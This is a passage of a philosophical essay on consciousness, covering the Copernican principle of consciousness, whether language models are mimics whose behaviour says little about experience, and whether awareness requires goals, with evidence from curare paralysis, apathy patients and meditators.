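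Without evidence to the contrary, cosmologists assume that we are not at the centre of the universe. Schwitzgebel and Pober extend this to minds. Their Copernican principle of consciousness is that humans are not special among behaviourally sophisticated beings in having experiences. If a thousand species wrote poetry and built monuments, but only humans felt anything, we would be inexplicably lucky. *Neurons Aren't Special* (2024), an earlier post on Schwitzgebel's blog, uses this argument against the idea that consciousness depends on fine details of our neurons, such as their calcium channels, which few of the thousand species would share.

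In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), Schwitzgebel explains why he doesn't rely on two more familiar arguments. The first is that consciousness best explains sophisticated behaviour. But people keep their balance largely without conscious effort, and computers play chess better than any human without being conscious. A sceptic about alien consciousness also denies what this argument assumes. In the second, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. The person would keep saying that nothing had changed, so their consciousness presumably wouldn't have faded. Schwitzgebel doubts that chips could do exactly the same job, since neurons depend on chemical processes such as the diffusion of nitric oxide. Even if they could, the person's introspection would receive the same signals as before, so the person wouldn't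 notice if their experience faded.

### Ten-fingered boulders

Without restrictions, Copernican reasoning leads to absurd results. Schwitzgebel and Pober consider the class of all things weighing between 5 grams and 500 kilograms. If we assume we are nothing special in this class, we should expect many boulders to have ten fingers, as we do.

Schwitzgebel and Pober set two conditions for inferring from our own case that other members of a class share a property. The property has to be special, and we must not already have good reason to think that the rest of the class differs from us in that respect. The class of things containing carbon fails the second condition because it includes lumps of coal, which we already know are less conscious than we are. They use playing cards to explain "special". Any particular sequence of five cards has a probability of less than one in 300 million, but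 a royal flush in spades is special because, unlike a mixed hand, it wins the game, strikes people as remarkable, and takes few words to describe. Schwitzgebel and Pober think consciousness easily qualifies as special, since many philosophers regard it as the main source of value in life, and a person who learned that they would never be conscious again would be dismayed.

The restriction on classes is enough to rule out the boulder case, because we know that boulders have no fingers. Aliens' fingers are a better test of the restriction on properties. We don't know how many fingers other sophisticated species have, so the class is acceptable, and only the requirement that the property be special stops us from concluding that ten is the usual number.

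Likelihoods can handle this case without that requirement. We are nearly a hundred times more likely to have ten fingers if nearly all sophisticated species have ten than if one in a hundred does. Finding echolocation on Earth similarly favours the hypothesis that it is common. But the hypothesis that nearly all sophisticated species have ten fingers starts out very improbable, because aliens could have any number of fingers or none. On this approach, whether an observer could have lacked consciousness matters more than whether consciousness is special.

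### From not being special to a default

The principle doesn't imply that every sophisticated species is conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober say we would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2 percent of these species were, but less so if 20 percent were. They therefore need a further step to reach what they call default liberalism, the view that we may attribute consciousness to any behaviourally sophisticated being unless we have a specific reason for doubt.

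They justify this step by appealing to simplicity and symmetry. If some sophisticated species are conscious and others aren't, that is unlikely to be arbitrary, and the two groups should differ in some other striking way. Suppose explorers meet aliens who build spacecraft but never seem to represent themselves, or can't learn flexibly. These abilities are essential to consciousness according to some theories, so the explorers would have a reason to doubt that the aliens are conscious. They would also have a reason for doubt if they opened one up and found only solid wood inside. If the explorers find no such difference, they should assume that the aliens are conscious.

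This step could fail if the important difference were chemical. Someone who thinks that only cells like ours produce experience can propose our chemistry as the striking difference, and explorers could discover it with a microscope. Pober and Schwitzgebel answer that we have no positive reason to think our chemistry is special among those that support sophisticated behaviour. This is a reasonable starting point, but it applies the Copernican principle a second time, so the symmetry argument doesn't provide independent support against this view.

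### Does "observer" mean a conscious being?

The objection from Vacchablogga seems to apply here too. If only one species in a thousand is conscious, its members will be the ones who marvel at their luck. Schwitzgebel and Pober consider adding Carter's qualification that our position must allow observers to exist, and point out that the result depends on what counts as an observer.

If observers have to be conscious, the principle implies only that we aren't special among conscious beings. We could still infer that we aren't much more conscious than the others, but the principle wouldn't help us decide whether aliens are conscious at all. If an observer is anything that behaves in a sophisticated way, unconscious species that behave this way count too, and the original principle already includes the qualification. Schwitzgebel and Pober offer this behavioural definition as one reply to worries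 about the reference class. They also reply that Copernican reasoning is legitimate wherever we don't yet know how the rest of the class compares with us.

Ignorance about other cases isn't enough to justify generalising from one's own. Suppose some people know that other planets exist but know nothing about conditions on them. Supporting life is surely a special property, and they have no evidence that other planets lack it, so their reasoning satisfies both restrictions. They would still be wrong to conclude from their own planet that most planets are habitable. The answer to the selection objection therefore depends on the behavioural definition.

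Cosmology gives good reason to use that definition. An unconscious species could build telescopes, measure the age of the universe and notice that it matches the lifetime of a typical star, and Dicke's explanation would work as well for them as for us. Defining observers as conscious beings can also cause trouble. The usual explanation of why a planet supports life is that there are many planets. *Panpsychism and Ensemble Explanations* argues that panpsychism, here the view that most conscious subjects are inanimate physical things, undermines this explanation. If rocks were conscious, lifeless planets would have conscious subjects too.

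This also shows a difference between consciousness and habitability. An uninhabitable planet has nobody on it, but if brain cells didn't support experience, there could still be humans on Earth talking about consciousness. On the behavioural definition, consciousness is therefore like echolocation, and the second row of the table applies.

But a definition that suits cosmology may not suit this question. Although nobody could discover that they were unconscious, that doesn't settle the matter here, just as it didn't for the surgical patient. Her waking was evidence because she might not have woken. Similarly, anyone using the second row of the table has to assume that they might have been one of the unconscious aliens. A critic will say that nobody could have been one, because there is no such thing as being an unconscious alien.

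The behavioural definition doesn't assume that aliens are conscious, so Schwitzgebel and Pober's argument isn't circular. But the definition does assume that the person reasoning might have turned out not to be conscious, which the selection objection denies. Schwitzgebel and Pober give no separate argument for this assumption, and the definition's usefulness in cosmology doesn't justify it.

The choice can change the answer even in a simple case. Garisto adds zombies, which behave like people but have no experiences, to his prison example. The human prisoners are arranged so that a prisoner who knows he is human has no reason to favour the larger block over the smaller. But suppose three times as many zombies share a prisoner's evidence in the larger block as in the smaller one. If he thinks he is equally likely to be a human or a zombie, his evidence favours the larger block by a factor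 of 2. This effect disappears as the probability he gives to being a zombie falls to zero.

### A view from outside

Schwitzgebel had noticed the difficulty earlier, in *The Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2020). He preferred to define observers by their behaviour but called the issue an "argumentative quagmire", and tried to avoid it by looking at humans from outside. He imagined 999 unconscious technological species, conscious humans, and one other conscious species that secretly watches them all. These Unbiased Observers would see nothing about humans to suggest that only we, among the thousand species, had experiences. In the 2025 version, visitors with a consciousness detector test one species after another. If every species failed until humans passed, the visitors would think something extraordinary was going on.

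They would be right, but this shows only that humans would be extraordinary *if* few species were conscious. Visitors who had surveyed 999 dead planets would also find Earth extraordinary, but that gives us no reason to think most planets are habitable. The visitors' result would be good evidence for *them* if they had chosen humans without regard to whether we were conscious. In the example with a thousand materials, a single randomly chosen species that passed the test would favour 900 working materials over ten by a factor of 90. We didn't learn that we are conscious through a random choice like this.

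A defender can compare the visitors to the guard who watched the firing squad and reached a conclusion the prisoner could share. Whether or not brain cells supported experience, there would have been humans on Earth for the visitors to test, just as the prisoner would have been in the yard, dead or alive. Someone who thinks of themselves as a particular human animal can therefore adopt the visitors' reasoning, but someone who thinks of themselves as a subject of experience who could not have existed without being conscious can't. The dispute about observers thus depends on what a person is, which the visitors' outside perspective doesn't settle.

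Hartle and Srednicki say that people commit a "selection fallacy" when they calculate likelihoods as though some physical process had picked them at random, without evidence of any such process. On their view, the number of intelligent beings on Jupiter makes no difference to how probable our data are, because we haven't observed Jupiter's inhabitants. But they allow people to build an assumption of typicality into their priors. *Typicality Defended* disputes the calculation, arguing that a theory's probabilities for all the possible observations should add up to 1, in which case the likelihoods do favour typicality. Applying this argument to consciousness would require deciding whether being an unconscious alien counts as having a possible observation.

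The Copernican principle is most convincing as a claim about priors. Theories on which one kind of chemistry produces experience, while a thousand others produce the same sort of behaviour without it, seem arbitrary before anyone considers which species they belong to. This fits Schwitzgebel and Pober's description of their principle as a default that evidence can overturn. The principle's support therefore comes from our dislike of arbitrary differences rather than from our own consciousness, which shows only that at least one material can support consciousness. We judge that others probably can too because we dislike such differences, and someone who doesn't share that dislike has no reason to change their mind about other materials on learning that they are conscious.

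### Why robots get a different default

Schwitzgebel and Pober don't think we should always treat a robot and an alien visitor alike, even if the robot behaves just as impressively. They argue that many robots and AI systems are mimics, and that a mimic's behaviour is poor evidence of consciousness.

Their account of mimicry starts with animals. A monarch butterfly's colouring is a sign that it is toxic. On the standard account, the viceroy butterfly has similar colouring because predators that avoid monarchs then avoid viceroys too. The viceroy might also be toxic, but its colouring doesn't show this, because the predators' reaction explains the colouring just as well if the viceroy is harmless. In general, a mimic has a feature because that feature resembles one that something else has, and because of how an audience reacts to the resemblance. A simple example is a toy that plays the word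 "hello" when a child switches it on. People usually say hello to greet someone, but the toy plays the word because its designers knew how children would react.

Schwitzgebel and Pober apply this to large language models, AI systems that first learn to reproduce patterns in human writing. The outputs of this initial training depend on the writing, so a different world would have changed them only by changing the writing. Later training can reward correct answers and successful actions, which makes the systems less like pure mimics, but Schwitzgebel and Pober think the systems' humanlike language still comes mainly from the initial training. The argument would not apply to systems that learned mainly by pursuing goals in the real world, and it does not apply to young children, who learn words by imitation but cry because they are unhappy.

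The argument removes one reason for thinking that mimics are conscious. It doesn't show that they are unconscious, and other evidence could still show that they are conscious. A demanding audience might even force a mimic to acquire what it imitates, since the obvious way to behave reliably as if it had a long-term memory is to have one.

*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) objects to doubts of this kind by arguing that if we suspend judgement about a machine whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's, we should suspend it about other people too, since we have no direct access to their experiences either. This would follow if behaviour were our only evidence, but we also know something about where the behaviour came from. Two banknotes can look identical, and it is still reasonable to trust the one from a bank and doubt the one from a forger. Human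 cries of pain, unlike a mimic's, weren't designed to copy those of another species that feels pain. The objection is stronger against anyone who claims to know that a perfect mimic feels nothing.

Mimics also pose a problem for the Copernican principle. If we knew that many AI systems were behaviourally sophisticated but unconscious, we would know that we were special among sophisticated beings, just as we are special among things containing carbon. Schwitzgebel and Pober suggest that mimics may be rare in the universe, since mimicry needs unusual conditions, or that we could exclude them from the class of sophisticated beings. They also point out that the mimicry argument gives us reason only to doubt that such systems are conscious, so we may not know that any of them are unconscious.

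Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about machines that aren't mimics. Pober would assume that present computer chips can't support consciousness until we have a reason to think they can. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept that consciousness doesn't require our own chemistry, we need an argument to rule out silicon chips in particular. The thousand alien species don't settle this disagreement, even if many of them are conscious. We are supposing that they evolved, and chemists doubt that life could use silicon in place of carbon as the backbone of its molecules. The aliens would show that living things with a variety of chemistries can be conscious, and Pober could accept that without changing his mind about chips.

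## Why might awareness require goals?

Awareness may depend less on what a being is made of than on what it is trying to do. All the animals we are confident have experiences also seek some things and avoid others, but this might only reflect how they evolved. Animals that don't look for food or avoid danger die out, so we would be unlikely to meet an aware being that wanted nothing, even if such beings were possible. A survey of animals therefore can't show that awareness requires goals, and we would need an argument about what awareness is or how it works.

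### Four senses of having a goal

People use the word "goal" for a thermostat's setting and for a lifelong ambition. Four senses matter here.

| Sense | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Keeping a variable near a set point | A thermostat holds a room near 20 degrees |
| Valence | Finding some states good and others bad | Hunger distresses a baby, and milk calms it |
| Planning | Representing an outcome and choosing actions to bring it about | A commuter leaves early to catch a train |
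| Norm acceptance | Taking it that one ought to do something | A bookkeeper adds up a column again because the total ought to be right |

Regulating something, finding things good or bad, planning, and accepting that one ought to act can occur separately. A thermostat regulates temperature but presumably doesn't find the cold bad. A newborn finds hunger bad long before it can plan a meal, and a burglar can plan a robbery without accepting that he ought to commit it.

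If regulation is enough for having a goal, every living thing has goals, because every living cell regulates its own chemistry. The claim that awareness requires goals would then rule out very little. If a goal has to be a norm that someone accepts, the claim probably rules out most animals. The claim could also be about all experience, including that of self-aware beings, or only about self-awareness, in which case it might not apply to a newborn's pain.

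Some theories link feeling to staying alive without claiming that feeling requires it. In *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, Solms and Friston (2018) propose sufficient conditions for saying that a being has feelings, based partly on the minimal physical conditions for being alive. If they are right, anything that meets the conditions has feelings, but something that doesn't meet them might have feelings too.

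### Trusting one's own mind

One argument for linking awareness to goals starts from how people justify beliefs. A woman believes there is a plate on her desk. If someone asks her why, she says she can see it. If they ask why she trusts what she sees, she might say that her visual system is there to inform her about the objects around her, and that it is working well. She can support this by recalling that the world as she sees it has been coherent, with few anomalies. But then she is relying on her memory to serve its purpose, and any other check would also rely on some part of her mind.

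The argument generalises from her case:

1. A reflective reasoner who holds a justified belief has some account of why it is likely to be true.
2. That account relies on her own faculties and judgement to do certain jobs well.
3. Some of these are jobs that she has to do herself, such as checking a proof.
4. If she relies on herself to do a job well, then by her own lights she ought to do it well.
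5. So a reflective reasoner with justified beliefs about what *is* the case accepts at least one claim about what *ought* to be.

Probability theory provides some support for the first premise. If a driver believes that a fuel gauge reads "full" whether or not the tank is full, much as the coarse net brings up a large fish on every cast, she can't consistently be certain that the tank is full because of the gauge's reading. Likewise, the woman can't consistently keep trusting her eyes if she thinks they would show her a plate in any case. But this only rules out relying on a source that one believes is unreliable. A being that relies on its eyes without having any opinion about their reliability doesn't break any rule of probability.

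The fourth premise is the most contentious. The argument for it relies on an analogy between a person and a fork. Someone who eats with a fork expects it to work, and in that sense thinks it ought to. A mathematician who relies on her own checking of a proof is both the user and the tool, so it would be inconsistent for her to count on the checking without caring whether she does it properly.

In this argument, believing that one ought to do something means only having that action as a set point and acting to bring it about. On this definition, the norm acceptance in the conclusion is a kind of regulation that happens inside a thinker.

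A critic can try to restate these examples without the word "goal". A woman who sees a plate on a desk might say only that the plate is there *if* her visual system is reliable, and that she is fairly confident it is. A person using a fork might only predict that it will pick up food. These restatements seem adequate for eyes and forks, but they work less well for proofs. Nobody can justifiably believe that they have checked a proof unless they tried to read the notation correctly and go through the steps. Predicting that they will do this isn't enough, because they have to actually do it.

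The most persuasive part of the argument is that some kinds of reasoning are things we do, and we can't do them without trying to get them right. But the example of the woman and the plate doesn't fit this description. She looked up and saw the plate, and it is far from obvious that she had to try to do anything.

### Cats, kettles and theorem provers

Cats are an obvious problem for applying the argument widely. A cat seems to form an accurate picture of a room without thinking about what its eyes are for. We could say that it implicitly accepts that its eyes ought to inform it, but this is contrived, and we could make an equally contrived claim about a rock.

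Defenders of the argument reply that cats probably aren't reflective reasoners, so the argument doesn't apply to them. They also reply that the comparison with rocks is unfair. The best belief-based explanation of why a cat steers around furniture is that it believes its eyes show it where the furniture is, whereas attributing beliefs to a rock doesn't explain anything the rock does.

The second reply gives a good reason to think that cats have beliefs, but not that they accept norms. A kettle ought to switch itself off when the water boils, even though it doesn't accept any norm. Likewise, a cat's eyes ought to work in a certain way whether or not the cat accepts that they should. Some philosophers hold that a belief can count as knowledge only if the faculties behind it are working as they ought to. On that view, everything a cat knows depends on its faculties working as they ought to,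 but the cat doesn't need an opinion about how they ought to work.

Theorem provers raise a different difficulty. A program can start from the standard axioms for whole numbers and print one theorem after another. It would print the same theorems if an engineer built it into a larger system that had desires, so the truth of the theorems doesn't seem to depend on anyone's goals.

A defender can answer that the program has no justified beliefs, since it can't provide the source of its axioms or a reason to trust them. The mathematician who uses it can provide both, but only because she follows norms of her own. She has to check that the axioms match the textbook's, that somebody has tested the code, and that she has entered her question correctly.

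The critic's best response is to distinguish accuracy from justification. A system is accurate if its outputs match the facts under some consistent interpretation. Some systems meet this condition and others don't, and which ones do doesn't depend on what anybody ought to do. The defender can accept this and still hold that a mathematician needs norms to be justified in believing that a particular system is accurate. So accurate representation may well be possible without goals, even if nobody can justify a belief without them.

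Much therefore depends on what "reflective" means. People seldom ask where their beliefs come from, yet most of their everyday beliefs are true. We should expect evolution to produce many creatures like this, because consistent beliefs are useful and reflection is difficult. Defenders say that a reasoner who won't apply any standard to its own beliefs could believe anything, even contradictions, so no general claim could hold for such reasoners. That is true of incoherent reasoners, but a creature can be coherent without ever considering where its beliefs come from. The conclusion also risks being true by definition if the only test of whether a system is reflective enough is whether it accepts the right norms.

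### How far do the norms reach?

Someone could accept that her eyes and her colleagues ought to do their jobs but deny that she ought to do hers. An example about a company's accounts is meant to show that she should. A hundred bureaucrats keep the records one after another, and none of them knows her place in the sequence. Each is somewhat tempted to falsify the records, but wants even more to know how much money the company has. If they all reason the same way, one who decides to falsify the records should conclude that everyone before her did too. The records she inherited are then sound only if she is first, which has a probability of 1 in 100. Her knowledge of the company's finances therefore depends on her own honesty.

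The example needs unusual assumptions, since most people know roughly where they come in a sequence and few can assume that their predecessors reasoned exactly as they do. It also explains honesty in real research poorly. Proofs are easier for others to check than most findings, so mathematicians have less reason than other researchers to fear that fraud has corrupted their field. If that fear were the main thing keeping researchers honest, mathematics should have more fraud than other fields, but it seems to have less. However, the argument doesn't need the bureaucrats, because a mathematician who relies on her own checking already has at least one norm that applies to her.

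Its conclusion also doesn't imply that a norm is correct just because reasoners have to accept it, or that anyone can derive every true "ought" from facts. Reasoners can still pursue almost any other goal, so someone who carefully checks her calculations may be working out how to poison a reservoir. The conclusion also allows for processes that don't reason at all.

A selection effect applies here too. A community that constantly deceived itself and never corrected its mistakes would not produce reasoners who could ask about norms. Anyone who asks will therefore find that they belong to a tradition that has mostly kept to its norms of inquiry, just as observers find that their planet is habitable. This doesn't show that most processes that handle information, or most beings with experiences, follow norms.

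The argument connects norm acceptance, in the thin sense, with reasoners who ask why their beliefs are likely to be true. Not every self-aware being does this. A man can know that he is the one with the toothache without ever wondering whether introspection is reliable. The argument shows even less about experience in general, which may not require self-awareness.

### Good and bad before red and round

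An argument about all experience has to apply to creatures that never justify anything. In *Why is anything conscious?*, Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) begin with living bodies. They note that a thermostat detects heat, but presumably it isn't like anything to be one, and they ask why processing information should ever have a felt quality.

Bennett and colleagues use the phrase "death grounds meaning" for their view that an organism registers whether a thing is good or bad before it registers neutral features, such as that the thing is red and round. This reverses the familiar order. On their account, the signals that reach a simple organism come without labels, but some physical states attract the organism and others repel it, and natural selection favours organisms that act to stay alive and reproduce. The organism then learns to sort the causes of these attractions and repulsions,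 because this helps it anticipate them.

On this account, an animal constructs redness out of valence (attraction and repulsion), rather than starting with a neutral label and attaching a feeling to it later. A creature that eats berries, for example, has no use for a category of red things until the category helps it tell nourishing berries from ones that will make it ill. In a complicated body, attraction and repulsion happen in many parts at once and over different lengths of time. Bennett and colleagues think that what seems to be a single quality, such as the smell of coffee, is the whole pattern of attraction and repulsion at a given moment.

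They support this with a mathematical model of learning. In the model, a *task* consists of some inputs and the outputs that count as correct for them. A *policy* is a set of commitments that guides the choice of output. Several policies will usually get everything right so far, and the model measures how little each one rules out. It calls this the policy's weakness:

w(π) = |E_π|

Here π is the policy, and E_π is the set of all possible combinations of commitments that include π. The recommended choice is the weakest correct policy.

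Suppose an animal has to avoid bitter leaves, and every bitter leaf it has met grew in the shade. "Avoid bitter leaves" and "avoid bitter leaves and be in the shade" both fit all of its experience. If there are four possible commitments, and any of them can go together, eight combinations include the first policy and only four include the second. The first policy is therefore weaker, and it will still work when the animal meets a bitter leaf in the sun.

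Bennett and colleagues state the priority of valence as a theorem, which they say shows that a learner that generalises as well as possible has to build its neutral categories out of good and bad. They also use the model to derive a series of selves. An organism with a first-order self can distinguish changes it causes from changes it only observes, so when it turns its head, it doesn't react as though the room had moved. An organism with a second-order self can also predict how another creature sees it, which helps prey work out whether a predator has noticed them.

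They argue that a first-order self is necessary and sufficient for experience. They think access-consciousness also requires a second-order self, because it involves being able to communicate meaning. They conclude that experience without access is probably common, access without experience is implausible, and zombies are impossible.

The proposed order is plausible for organisms. A bacterium has an obvious use for moving towards food, and much less use for a neutral description of it. The theorem is less help in showing that *every* aware being has goals. A task in the model already includes correct outputs, so the learners that the theorem describes have something to get right from the beginning. The theorem shows how such learners should form their categories, but leaves open whether there are aware beings of some other kind.

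The step from attraction to feeling is harder still. A thermostat is attracted to 20 degrees in the sense that it regulates the temperature towards that point. Bennett and colleagues can say that a thermostat has no first-order self, but a sceptic will ask why a system that can recognise its own effects should feel anything. They answer that an experience just *is* a body's interpretation of its own state as attractive or repellent, so there is nothing further to explain. Experience then requires valence almost by definition. Without that identity, the theorem is about which categories are useful, and it would hold equally for a creature that felt nothing.

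The identity also matters because valence could have come first in evolution without remaining necessary for experience. Some later creature might still experience colour and shape after it had stopped feeling anything as good or bad. Bennett and colleagues can rule this out only if experiences consist of valence, not if valence merely made them useful at first.

### Modelling what one's own actions will do

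A creature can find hunger bad without looking ahead. In *Am I Self-Conscious?*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston (2018) ties consciousness to the more demanding ability to infer what one's own actions will lead to. He concludes that consciousness requires self-consciousness.

Friston's argument begins with physics. If someone puts a drop of oil in a cup of water and comes back every three minutes, they can measure the drop each time. A drop of ink disperses, and soon there is nothing to measure. Friston is interested in things that, like the oil, keep returning to the same few states out of all those they could be in. People do this in a more elaborate way. They get up, brush their teeth, drink coffee and go to work each day, while their hearts and lungs repeat much shorter cycles.

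For a system like this, some states are far more probable than others. Information theory defines the *surprise* of a state *s* as

surprise(s) = −log p(s)

where p(s) is the probability of finding that kind of system in that state. This is a technical term and has nothing to do with feeling surprised. A fish on dry land is in a surprising state because fish are hardly ever found there. Friston argues that anything that keeps returning to its usual states must, on average, move towards states with low surprise.

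Statisticians use the same quantity, with the sign reversed, to measure how well data support a model. Friston therefore treats the system as a model of its own situation, and its states as evidence for that model. He calls such systems self-evidencing, and concludes that every biological process can be understood as a kind of inference. For example, the brain infers the causes of its sensations. Natural selection tests one kind of body after another against an environment, and the equation for how variants spread has the same form as a standard formula for updating estimates from new data.

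So far this concerns surprise in the present. Friston's account of consciousness depends on the surprise that a system can *expect* to follow from each thing it might do:

expected surprise of an action = sum of P(s | action) × surprise(s) over all the states *s* that might follow

Imagine a squirrel that is well fed 90 percent of the time and hungry 10 percent of the time. Using base-2 logarithms, being well fed has a surprise of 0.15 and being hungry has a surprise of 3.32. The squirrel is well fed now, so its present surprise is low and gives it no reason to move.

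| Action now | Chance of being well fed tonight | Chance of being hungry tonight | Expected surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 50% | 50% | 1.74 |
| Gather nuts | 80% | 20% | 0.79 |

A squirrel that can compare the two rows has a reason to gather nuts. To compare them, it needs a model that extends beyond the present, a property Friston calls temporal thickness. Because actions come before their consequences, a system can't infer what its actions will do unless it models the future. Friston thinks the model will also represent the past, since the present must have a place within the model's span of time. The further ahead the system looks, the more possible outcomes it has to consider, and it has to select one course of action.

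Friston calls systems with thick models "agents" and says they are more plausibly described as conscious because they have beliefs about what it is like to act. He also thinks this makes them self-conscious, since they model the consequences of *their own* actions. This kind of self-consciousness is weaker than full self-awareness. A cat judging a jump has to model where the jump will take it, but it doesn't have to think of itself as the one judging.

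Elsewhere in the essay he sets a higher standard for self-consciousness, suggesting that it requires a model that distinguishes oneself from others. He asks whether the idea of a self would mean anything to a creature that never thought about other minds. If all consciousness required this stronger kind of self-consciousness, creatures that can't think about other minds, possibly including newborn babies, would have no experiences. The essay is more plausible if experience requires only the weaker kind and thinking about others adds something to it.

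### Does the principle fit too many systems?

The usual objection to this approach is that almost everything that lasts is self-evidencing, including the oil drop and a virus. If self-evidencing were enough for consciousness, both would be conscious, and so would natural selection. If it is only necessary, the requirement rules out almost nothing, because anything that lasts long enough to have experiences will meet it.

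Friston himself asks whether all inference counts as consciousness. He compares a virus with a vegan. The virus responds to its surroundings in ways that reduce present surprise, and in his terms it makes inferences. But unlike the vegan, it doesn't compare possible futures. Natural selection doesn't either. It selects among rival organisms that already exist, whereas an agent simulates several futures and picks the action it expects to lead to the least surprise.

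This reply excludes the right cases, but it makes the connection between awareness and goals depend on planning rather than on the physics of lasting things, which also applies to oil drops. Friston argues that a system with a thick model must choose actions that minimise expected surprise, because a system that chose otherwise could not exist. But this holds at best on average and over the long run, since people who take up smoking or climb dangerous mountains can still live for a long time. The argument also leaves open whether planning brings experience with it.

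One of his illustrations is also too broad. He observes that people, unlike viruses, return to some states only after long intervals, as he does when he goes to midnight mass every Christmas. But Halley's comet returns about every 76 years without planning anything. Long cycles may indicate a thick model in living things, but they can't make a model thick.

A chess program is a harder case, because it compares enormous numbers of possible futures before choosing a move, yet few people think it feels anything. Friston could answer that a chess program isn't working to keep itself in the states that are typical of it, so its planning isn't self-evidencing. The general principle would then matter again, as one of two conditions that a conscious system has to meet. He doesn't claim to have proved that both conditions are right, and he writes that whether his distinction is useful "remains to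 be seen".

Friston's evidence that experience needs planning comes mostly from people who are losing consciousness. As someone falls into deep sleep or a coma, they stop responding to the world except by reflex, and reflexes deal only with the present. Friston suggests that a person's level of consciousness corresponds to how thick their model is. He adds that researchers who study minimally conscious patients often ask them to imagine an activity such as playing tennis.

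These studies can show that some unresponsive patients are aware, but they are poor evidence that awareness requires a thick model. To pass the test, a patient has to imagine a game of tennis, which takes the sort of model Friston describes. A patient who felt pain but couldn't imagine anything would fail, just as a patient who felt nothing would. The test would therefore detect only aware patients with thick models, whether or not there were aware patients without them.

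Friston also applies his account to the question of why there is experience at all. A person who wonders how they differ from an unconscious copy of themselves is doing a thought experiment, and he thinks an unconscious version of him could not have posed the problem because it could not have considered one. If he is right that thought experiments require a thick model, everyone who asks whether awareness needs goals can already plan. They would therefore find awareness and planning together in themselves even if most aware beings had never planned anything.

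## Can there be awareness without goals?

A single aware being without goals would show that awareness doesn't require them. Philosophers and neuroscientists have described several candidates, including a paralysed volunteer, patients with brain damage, meditators and imaginary creatures. Whether any of them is a counterexample depends on which of three things people could mean when they say that awareness requires goals.

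| Claim | Meaning | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Action claim | A being is aware only while it is acting | Someone who is aware while doing nothing |
| Current-goal claim | A being is aware only while it has a goal, even if it can't act on it | Someone who is aware at a time when they have no goals |
| Kind claim | Awareness arises only in kinds of being that have goals | An aware being of a kind that never has goals |

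The kind claim could be true even if the other two are false. A man who goes blind at forty can still dream in colour, so a person can experience colour without being able to see. But colour experience might still arise only in kinds of animal that can see.

### Awake but paralysed

Curare is a poison that paralyses the muscles. Nineteenth-century physiologists used it to keep animals still during experiments, and many people assumed it also dulled pain. *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object* recounts how the French physiologist Claude Bernard challenged this assumption. He found that a frog's limb still responded to a prick if he protected the limb from the drug. He also cited people who had survived curare poisoning and said they had stayed conscious while paralysed.

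The question became more urgent in the 1940s, when anaesthetists began giving curare to surgical patients. If the drug only paralysed people, a patient could feel the whole operation and be unable to tell anyone. In an experiment published in 1947, the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues at the University of Utah inject him with about two and a half times the dose that would stop his breathing, while they ventilated his lungs. When he could communicate again, he correctly described what they had said and done during the paralysis. The electrical activity recorded from his brain had stayed normal.

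The experiment had only one subject, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about everybody. Smith gave his report after he could act again, but he could hardly have got the details right unless he had followed events as they happened. If acting means moving one's body, the action claim is false.

A defender can say that Smith was still acting in his mind, for example by paying attention so that he could report accurately. This is probably true, but it turns the action claim into something close to the current-goal claim. Smith's goals were intact in every sense. His body was regulating itself, pain still felt bad, he could plan what he would say, and he presumably thought he ought to remember what happened. *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan, 2007) similarly argues that paralysed people in general are still disposed to act, and are frustrated partly because these dispositions don't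 lead to any movement.

### Patients who start almost nothing

To test the current-goal claim, we have to decide when somebody has a goal. In *Mental Reality*, the philosopher Galen Strawson discusses Louis, a man in a dreamless sleep. We would ordinarily say that Louis still intends to go to Paris next week, even though nothing is going through his mind. If goals like this count, almost every adult has goals all the time, and no human case could refute the claim. A more testable version is that a being is aware only while some goal is active, meaning that the goal is affecting what the being thinks, feels or does at that moment.

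Some patients with brain damage seem to have very few active goals. The neurologist Dominique Laplane introduced the idea of a "loss of psychic self-activation", which he and Bruno Dubois also called auto-activation deficit. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* describes people with this condition as hardly moving or speaking unless prompted. They lose interest in things that used to motivate them, show little emotion and report "mental emptiness". Many have damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, deep structures in a circuit involved in motivation. According to *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*, they tend to stay in the same place or position all day if nobody disturbs them.

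These patients are not in a coma. Prompting can partly reverse the condition for a while, and some patients have no other cognitive problems, so doctors can ask them what their quiet hours are like. A patient who says her mind was empty seems to be describing a time when she was awake but had no active goals. But not every patient would be a reliable witness. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient whose strokes caused both an auto-activation deficit and confabulation, in which people sincerely report things that never happened.

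Planning is the kind of goal these patients most clearly lack when left alone. Valence, the capacity to find things good or bad, seems weaker but not absent. *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* describes their reactions to emotional situations as poor and short-lived, which implies that they do have some reactions. They can also do what people ask of them, so they can take on someone else's goal.

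A defender of the current-goal claim could say that the patients have goals but can't start acting on them. This happens in a related condition called adynamia. According to *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, people with adynamia often know what they want to do and talk about their plans, but lack the drive to begin. The explanation fits less well when patients report that their minds are empty, since someone who wanted to do something but couldn't start would presumably notice wanting it.

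The defender might also ask how we know that the patients have any experiences between prompts. A doctor can learn about a quiet hour only by interrupting it with a question, which gives the patient the goal of remembering and answering. Every report therefore comes from someone who has a goal at the time. This selection effect would hide any difference between a patient who had experiences during the quiet hour and one who had none but later described the gap as emptiness. The patients' reports can't rule out that they lose awareness whenever they are left alone, though this seems unlikely, because they are awake and respond when someone speaks to them.

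The patients therefore weaken the current-goal claim without refuting it. They are good evidence that a person can be aware without planning anything at the time, but much weaker evidence that a person can be aware without finding anything good or bad. A patient who says her mind was empty might have overlooked a slight feeling of comfort.

### Meditators who report pure awareness

Some meditators describe experiences of "pure awareness", in which they are awake but have no thoughts and no sense of being a particular person. Unlike the patients, they are mostly healthy, and many have practised observing their own minds. Gamma and Metzinger (2021) studied these experiences in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, using an online survey in five languages that asked people to rate 92 items on a scale. Of the 3,627 responses, 1,403 were usable. Half of these respondents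 were 52 or older, 77 percent meditated regularly and 92 percent had no diagnosed mental disorder. The most common techniques were Vipassana and Zen, both Buddhist.

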